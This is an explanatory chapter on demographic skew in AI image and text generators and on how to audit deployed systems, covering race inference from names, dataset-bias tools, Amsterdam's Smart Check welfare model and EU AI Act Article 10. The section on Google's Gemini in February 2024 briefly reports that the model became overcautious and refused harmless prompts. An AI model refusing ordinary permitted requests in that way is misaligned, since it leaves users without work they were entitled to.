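Finally, the product may change the prompt without the user noticing. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests in more detail before passing them to DALL·E 3. In early trials the people depicted were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. Early versions of the tuned rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that the user wanted empty.

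### Skew in pictures and in text

One of the founding studies, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for "A photo of the face of" people in various jobs and compared the results with American employment statistics. Jobs with an uneven mix of men and women were often far more uneven in the images, and the software developers and pilots looked white regardless of the actual racial mix in those jobs. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) later found Black people in 9% of job portraits from Midjourney, 5% from Stable Diffusion and 2% from DALL·E 2, compared with about 13% of American workers.

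Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested two more recent products, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. He requested 400 photorealistic pictures from each product for each of four prompts that didn't mention sex or race, and used software to classify the faces.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
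|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| **All four** | **29.4%** | **93.7%** |

Women made up 61.5% of the people across both products, but neither product's own share was close to that average. The software classified about 96% of the faces from each product as white. It classified only six of the 3,200 faces as Asian, though nearly 60% of the world's people live in Asia. Such software makes mistakes, but not enough to explain a gap of that size.

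The choice of prompts can change whether the same generator depicts more men or more women. In early trials, DALL·E 3 depicted mostly women. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", 86% of the people DALL·E 3 depicted were men. But *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found that 78.3% of DALL·E 3's critical-care doctors for adults were women. A claim that a generator "favours men" therefore holds only for prompts like those tested.

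In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. Text generators can leave out sex and race, so the researchers required each profile to include gender and ethnicity. They compared more than 1.5 million profiles with official employment figures. On average, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low, a large shortfall for a group of that size. The Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high.

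The White share was 31 percentage points too low. Part of that gap arises because American statistics can count one worker as both White and Hispanic, while fewer than 1% of the profiles had more than one label.

The models sometimes reversed the real pattern for sex. Google's Gemini 2.5 depicted 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers as women, compared with real figures of 15% and 20%. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a similar finding for stories by ChatGPT, which over-represented women in some male-dominated jobs, perhaps because developers had tried to prevent bias. Correcting bias by sex doesn't necessarily correct bias by ethnicity. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) examined stories in which the sexes differed by only about 2% in representation, but disparities by ethnicity exceeded 10%.

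### How much of the skew the model adds

Researchers say that a model amplifies an imbalance when its output is more uneven than some reference. The simplest measure is

amplification = group's share of the outputs − group's share of the reference

The reference can be the training data or the real workforce. A negative result means the group appears less often in the generator's output than in the reference. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's pictures were women. The table compares that figure with two sets of training pictures and with the workforce figure in Gupta and Brown (2026), *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

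| Reference | Women in the reference | Women in the outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pictures captioned "engineer" | 25% | 10% | −15 points |
| Those whose captions don't mention sex | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| American engineers, 2023 | 16% | 10% | −6 points |

The first two rows differ because women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned sex. The researchers' prompts did not mention sex, so images whose captions also leave it out are the fairer comparison. Compared with those images, the model did not add to the imbalance between men and women.

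Seshadri and colleagues repeated this for 62 occupations. To average over jobs that lean towards men and jobs that lean towards women, they measured how much further the outputs were from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A is G's distance from 50 minus T's distance from 50, so for engineers it is 40 − 25, or 15. The formula fails when the majority sex differs between the two sets of pictures. If T were 27.3 and G were 78.3, A would be only 5.6, even though the share of women had risen by 51 points. The team therefore left such jobs out.

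| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.6 points |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.7 |
| Only the captions most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |
| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many captions state the person's sex and the model only has to follow them. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.1 points. Even so, most of the amplification in the first row came from comparing short prompts with more informative captions.

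This explains the skew, but someone who types "an engineer" still gets nine men for every woman. The explanation also suggests a remedy, since rewriting the captions to resemble real prompts might help more than a developer would expect from looking at the pictures alone. The study covers two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data were public. Outsiders can't repeat it on commercial generators whose training data are secret, so most audits compare the generator's images with the workforce instead.

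Gupta and Brown compared how four generations of Stable Diffusion depicted 20 occupations with the American workforce. The share of women was on average 20 to 31 percentage points too low, depending on the version. Progress was uneven. Men made up 77% of the people depicted by the two oldest versions, 81% by the third and 70% by the newest. One version depicted only 31% of hair stylists as women, when the real figure is 92%. Exaggerated stereotyping can't explain this result, because hair stylists are stereotypically women.

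### Too few, stereotyped or all alike

A group can appear too rarely, mainly in stereotyped roles, or with too little variety. Suppose women are 20% of engineers and 80% of nurses, and a generator makes equal numbers of pictures of each job. If 10% of its engineers and 60% of its nurses are women, it shows too few women in both jobs. If the figures are 0% and 100%, women are half of all the people depicted, which is the correct share, but every picture follows the stereotype. Even if the figures for both jobs are exactly right, the pictures can have too little variety, for example if every woman is 25 years old and has the same face.

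Generators can also stereotype people through the rank they give them or the way they describe them. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined 4,400 pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff. Men were 68.5% of the people overall but up to 90% of those in leadership positions. An early study cited by *Neutrality Bites* found that stories written by GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. Adding more women to such stories would not remove that difference.

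The attractiveness of generated faces also varies by race. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators with prompts that never mentioned beauty. On their main automated measure of attractiveness, faces from prompts for White people scored 0.61 standard deviations above those from prompts for Black people. The measure itself might favour White faces, but the gap among photographs of real people was only 0.23, so the generators widened it.

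The lack of variety is clearest in text. Two of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested made every worker in the typical occupation the same sex. Gemini varied more but still made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. OpenAI found that only 46% of its prompts for images of individuals produced both men and women in 20 attempts with GPT-4o's image generator. Age also varies little in images, and fewer than 3% of the depicted anaesthesia and intensive-care staff looked over 60.

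### Which share is right

Four image generators prompted for "a scientist" produced 0%, 4%, 32% and 76% women, according to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025). About 30% of scientists are women, so the generator at 32% nearly matches the current workforce but is 18 points short of an equal split.

Whether a group appears too often or too rarely can depend on the standard used for comparison. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found that women made up 60.3% of the critical-care doctors for children in Stable Diffusion 3.0's pictures.

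| Standard | Women | Verdict on 60.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully qualified American specialists | 49.6% | 10.7 points too many |
| American doctors training in the specialty | 65.2% | 4.9 points too few |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10.3 points too many |

Images that match the present workforce show who does a job now, but they also repeat the effects of past exclusion. Van der Linden and colleagues use official figures as a description, not an ideal. The workforce also differs between countries, and most prompts don't name a country.

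Equal shares are easy to define for two sexes, but for ethnic groups they depend on how many groups people are divided into. Each group would get 25% if there were four and 10% if there were ten. Matching the world's population might suit a product with users everywhere, but not a picture of a village school in Norway.

The remaining option is to use the user's context. OpenAI writes that its data do not imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wants results better suited to each user's location. But location is only a rough guide, because a user in Oslo may want a picture of a clinic in Nairobi.

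The purpose of a picture seems a better guide to whom it should show than a fixed share for each group. A medical textbook should show patients who resemble the people who get the disease, and *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* found that four generators failed to do this across 29 diseases. A careers leaflet may reasonably show a higher share of women among engineers than the profession has now. A generic request such as "a person" has no fact to match, so a wide range of people is a sensible default.

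### Google's Gemini in February 2024

A default of that kind caused problems in Google's Gemini chatbot, which began generating images of people in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to depict white people. Google turned the feature off within three weeks.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become overcautious and refused harmless prompts.

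Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the company would also change its structure, product guidelines and launch process, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google had restored pictures of people by January 2026, when Balestri tested them.

Gemini's mistake was to apply one standard of diversity to every prompt. A range of people suits "someone walking a dog" but misinforms anyone who asks for German soldiers in 1943. OpenAI later tested for this mistake with prompts such as "The founding fathers", and the people depicted had the expected characteristics 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o's generator. A model that never varied the people it depicted could also do well on that test, so developers need to test for too little variety as well. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025)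 tested for both faults and found that most models avoided misplaced diversity but showed too narrow a range of people.

OpenAI has since become less open about such results. Its 2025 document gave figures for sex, race and skin tone, but its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) give none.

### Effects on viewers

Alvero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Guilbeault and others, which found that ordinary online images can carry more gender bias than text and shape viewers' beliefs. They also cite a 2025 paper by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki reporting that AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes.

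In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 American adults rated applicants for a customer-service job. One group saw applicants with AI-generated faces, another saw ordinary photographs, and a third saw retouched ones. Everyone also rated the same 12 real candidates, with the same photographs and qualifications. People who had seen the generated faces put 72.5% of these candidates forward for an interview, compared with 77.4% for people who had seen ordinary photographs. The group that had seen generated faces also rated the candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

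The team preregistered the experiment, fixing its main analyses in advance, but did not measure beliefs about any group. It also picked unusually attractive generated faces, whose average rating of 5.75 out of 7 was higher than that of any generator in its audit. These faces also differed from the photographs in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not have caused the effect. Because the experiment covered one job in one session, it can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up in people who see such pictures every day.

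## Auditing representation in systems in use

An organisation that already uses a model can check it for the faults described so far. Regulators, journalists and researchers can too, but outsiders usually have less access to the system, which limits what they can find.

### The audit step by step

In the invented city, the health department uses hospital records to choose 5,000 of its 500,000 adults for home visits. An audit of its model would have six steps.

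| Step | In the invented city | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the system claims to represent | The scores rank all adults by health need | Documents or public statements |
| 2. Find reference data | The census and a health survey of randomly chosen residents | None |
| 3. Compare composition | Patients' ages, incomes and districts against the census | The training data, or counts from it |
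| 4. Test the target against an independent measure of the construct | Nurses examine people who have similar scores | Scores, plus the training target to explain a mismatch |
| 5. Measure performance by group, with margins of error | The share of each group's sickest residents that the model selects | Outputs, true outcomes and group membership |
| 6. Repeat after deployment | The same checks every year and after any major change | Current outputs and new outcomes |

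The first step matters because nobody can test a vague claim. No result could count against the department if it says only that its model "supports community health". But if it says that the scores rank all adults by health need, an auditor can show that the claim is false, because 440,000 adults have no score.

Comparing a dataset's composition with that of the population can show who is missing. If 30% of the city's adults have no car but only 18% of the hospital's patients lack one, the records probably leave out people who find it hard to get to the hospital. A close match would be weaker evidence that the records represent the city's adults well, because patients may still differ from other residents of the same age and income, as the respondents to the vaccine surveys did.

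Suppose that, to test the target, nurses examine 200 people with similar scores, half from poor districts and half from rich ones, and find an average of 3.4 chronic conditions in the poor districts and 2.6 in the rich ones. If the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, the margin of error on the difference of 0.8 is about ±0.55, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The scores understate need in the poor districts.

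Auditors can show that a system is biased from its scores alone, but they need to know its training target to explain the bias. The researchers who studied the health-cost score had inside access, so they could trace its bias to the label it was trained to predict. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products on photographs they supplied, so they needed only the products' outputs to find errors, but they could not establish what caused them.

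Measuring performance also requires outcomes for people the model did not select, so nurses would have to examine a random sample of them, with enough people from each group for a useful margin of error.

Even a good audit goes out of date. If a private clinic closes and its patients move to a hospital, the hospital's model will start scoring people unlike those in last year's audit.

### Inferring a group from a name and address

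Auditors can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race for loans other than mortgages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that regulators have therefore inferred race from people's names and addresses. They used this method in a 2013 case over car loans and ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million. Republican staff of a congressional committee called the method "junk science". Draft insurance rules in Colorado would also allow it.

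The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually taken from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum in the denominator covers every group, so the probabilities add up to 1.

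The example below uses invented figures for a woman whose surname is most common among White people but who lives in an area with many Black residents.

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Share of the group living in her area | Product (per 10,000) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 4 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 10% |

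Her surname alone suggests that she is White, but adding her address makes Black the most likely group. A later version of the method, BIFSG, also multiplies each group's probability by the share of that group with her first name. If that name is three times as common among White people as among Black or Hispanic people, her probabilities become 56% White, 38% Black and 6% Hispanic, making White the most likely group again.

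The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for instance when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

### How the likeliest group distorts a gap

An auditor with these probabilities may assign each person to the likeliest group. If 100 people had the woman's original probabilities, all of them would be counted as Black, although about 40 would not be Black.

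Xin and colleagues measured the effect on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter register records self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same sex and age group in the same postal area. They then compared the premium gaps between racial groups when voters were grouped by self-reported race and when they were grouped by the race BIFSG rated most likely.

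The inferred labels were right for 81% of voters, which sounds good. But they were right for only 65% of Black voters, and they classed another 32% as White. Such errors mix the groups together. The average premium for people labelled j becomes

average for label j = Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (average for group k)

By reported race, the average premium for Black voters was $2.66 a month higher than for White voters. About 22% of the people labelled Black were White, which lowers that label's average to $2.08 above the true White average. About 11% of those labelled White were Black, and with the other groups included, this raises the White label's average by $0.37. These labelling errors alone would shrink the gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

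| Monthly gap compared with White voters | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The gap for Black voters was 29% larger under inferred race than under reported race, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area. It is more likely to label a Black voter White if they live in a mostly White area, so the people it labels Black come disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. After adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger under inferred race ($2.27) than under reported race ($1.74).

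These premiums are averages for a standard driver, so the study can't show how much insurers actually charge people of different races. It does show that inferred labels can make one group's gap look smaller and another's look larger in the same audit. Finding no gap with inferred labels is therefore weak evidence that a lender or insurer is fair, and a regulator that does find a gap can't be confident of its size.

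Using the probabilities as weights, so that the woman counts as 0.6 of a Black person and 0.3 of a White person, accounts for the uncertainty about her race. But Xin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chen and others showing that weighted estimates can also be too high or too low.

Another option is to calculate the range of gaps that the data allow, as Kallus and others proposed in 2022. Suppose 100 people have the woman's original probabilities, 60 of them are Black, and a lender rejects 50 of the 100. Only 40 people are not Black, so at least 10 of the 50 rejected must be Black, and all 50 could be. The rejection rate for Black applicants is therefore between 17% and 83%. Such a range doesn't overstate what the data show, but it is often too wide to settle a dispute. The BIRDiE method gives a single estimate by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same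 race, area and other recorded characteristics.

Where the law allows, it is better to ask people for their own demographic information. An auditor could ask a random sample, although some people will refuse. Xin and colleagues also suggest having a trusted third party hold the demographic data and run the comparison without showing an insurer anyone's race.

### Tools that search data for faults

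Some tools check a dataset for warning signs before anyone trains or buys a model. Ceccon and colleagues designed one of them, the Data Bias Profile, with a separate measure to detect each of the three dataset faults they studied in their experiments.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. In the Adult dataset, 68% of people are men and 32% are women, so the figure is 0.36. This compares the groups only with each other. A minority that makes up 10% of both the data and the population would give 0.8, so an auditor still needs a census to judge whether anyone is missing.
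- Separation difference looks for label bias by checking whether a model finds it harder to tell positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group.
- The third measure is the same score they used in their experiments for how well a second model can guess people's group. A high score means that revealing features are present, but not that they do harm.

Separation difference combines four probabilities:

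SD = [(P₁ − P₂) + (P₃ − P₄)] / 2

P₁ is the chance that the model scores a random positive case from the advantaged group above a random negative case from the disadvantaged group. P₂ is the same chance with the groups swapped. P₃ and P₄ are the chances that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative case when both come from the advantaged group or both from the disadvantaged group, respectively. If the four values are 0.92, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.81, the separation difference is 0.12.

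When Ceccon and colleagues added faults to their datasets, each measure generally rose with its own fault and stayed fairly flat with the others. The main exception was Compas, where separation difference barely changed when labels were wrong. The profile also gave some indication of whether removing a revealing feature would help. In Adult, it showed strong revealing features when the groups were married and unmarried people, and removing the most revealing one sharply reduced the disparity between them. In Folktables, where such features were weak, removing one made little difference.

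The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias, and it compares only two groups at a time. More seriously, separation difference can be high even when every label is correct. If one group really has fewer positive cases, a model will tend to give its members lower scores, which reduces P₂. Ceccon and colleagues accept that the data alone may not be enough to distinguish a biased dataset from a real difference between groups.

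Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool to detect biases in medical data sets that can lead a model to learn an irrelevant clue instead of the disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic's pictures often include a ruler, because doctors use one to track a tumour's growth. A model could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer, then fail on a patient's own smartphone picture.

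The tool, G-AUDIT, measures two properties of each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call them utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If half of all images show cancer and rulers appear in exactly those images, knowing whether an image contains a ruler removes all the uncertainty. If rulers are equally common in both halves, utility is zero. For detectability, the tool trains a model to guess the attribute from the image and measures how much information the guesses give about the true value. An attribute is a risky shortcut if it scores high on both utility and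 detectability.

The team applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

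Image size is unrelated to cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The model could still infer the original size after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions.

Skin colour had no utility in this collection, so it was not a shortcut. A model trained on these images could still work less well on dark skin, because skin colour could also have no utility in a collection with very few dark-skinned patients.

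To estimate how much a shortcut could harm performance, the team added an artificial mark to images. They linked the mark to the label about as strongly as the real attributes were, then reversed the link in the test data. The trained model's probability of correctly ranking a random pair of malignant and benign images fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the link is unlikely to reverse completely in real clinics.

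The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 extracts from medical notes, labelled for language that might stigmatise patients, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all obstetric patients were women.

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that the tool would automatically find shortcuts like the chest drains in X-rays, but this requires a record of which patients had a drain. An expert must also decide whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age may be for cancer. The tool assumes that the labels are correct, so it would not show that a hospital had used cost as a measure of illness.

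### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what such advice recommends and still ended up with a biased model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and selected which to send to investigators. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

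The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The training data differed greatly from the population the model would assess. Officials had labelled more than half of the past cases "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

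Lighthouse published these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset were labelled "investigation worthy". When those shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all four measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

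The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

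To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Among past cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the label, and in the next test the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap in the table's last measure grew substantially, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

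In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also wrote that the model was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but mostly increased it, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

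Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people but not which people it flagged. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier tests, and chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of women and 10% of men (a ratio of 1.22), the margin of error on the 2.2-point difference would be about ±3 points, so the true difference could be zero. A pilot of this size could easily be too small to show whether the correction had worked.

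In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. He and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

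A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test could not have answered that objection. Stopping the project did not remove bias, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own tests.

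### Documentation and its use

The journalists could follow Smart Check's changes because Amsterdam had kept its code and documents and agreed to release them. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city to do this correctly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, this arrangement is a practical way for outsiders to audit sensitive data.

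The best-known form of documentation for datasets is the datasheet, which Gebru and others proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. When creators release a dataset, they answer a list of questions about how and why they made it. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with the methods survey researchers use to trace errors. Its 42 questions are for data from online platforms and are arranged by the stages of a study. They cover, for example, what construct the data measure, what the target population is, which users the selection rules leave out, and who the annotators were.

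These questions cover much of the first four steps of an audit, and an outsider often cannot reconstruct the answers later. The answers on a completed sheet may still be false, though, and a team could accurately report that it used cost as a label for illness without noticing the problem.

The evidence on use is limited and discouraging. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) write in *Metric Hub* that developers of medical models rarely report a systematic evaluation of their data. Many instead assume that the data are good if the model performs well, but a model can perform well on test data that have the same faults as its training data. The team has collected 60 measures of data quality, with guidance on choosing between them. Eighteen compare distributions, such as a sample's with its target population's.

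Public bodies have skipped basic checks too. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. In 2023, Fröhling and colleagues were still planning to test the Total Error Sheets with users, so it remains unclear how much such forms improve the datasets people later build.

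### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make part of this work compulsory for developers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software and some medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. If a system does not learn from data, these rules apply only to its test data.

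The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so developers must be ready to defend their choice between data that match the population's proportions and data that cover every group. Technical standards were meant to help, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives that delay as one reason for postponing the rules.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the requirement for representative data in place, but moved the dates:

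| Systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A biased recruitment tool sold in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet Article 10.

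The amendments also widened the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Article 10(5) gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a replaces it and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require these added groups to look for bias.

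The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. Europe's data-protection authorities objected in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and asked that it remain strictly necessary. Lawmakers restored that stricter test, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

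1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
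6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The permission already applies, so developers can test their systems before the duty begins. But two of the conditions are poorly suited to a thorough audit. The ban on access by others seems to prevent an organisation from giving its sensitive data to an outside auditor. This makes arrangements like Amsterdam's, where the city ran the tests and shared only totals, more attractive. The deletion rule may also leave an organisation without the data it needs to repeat the audit. Smart Check appeared to be corrected before its pilot, and the city discovered the new bias only because it could still compare groups afterwards.
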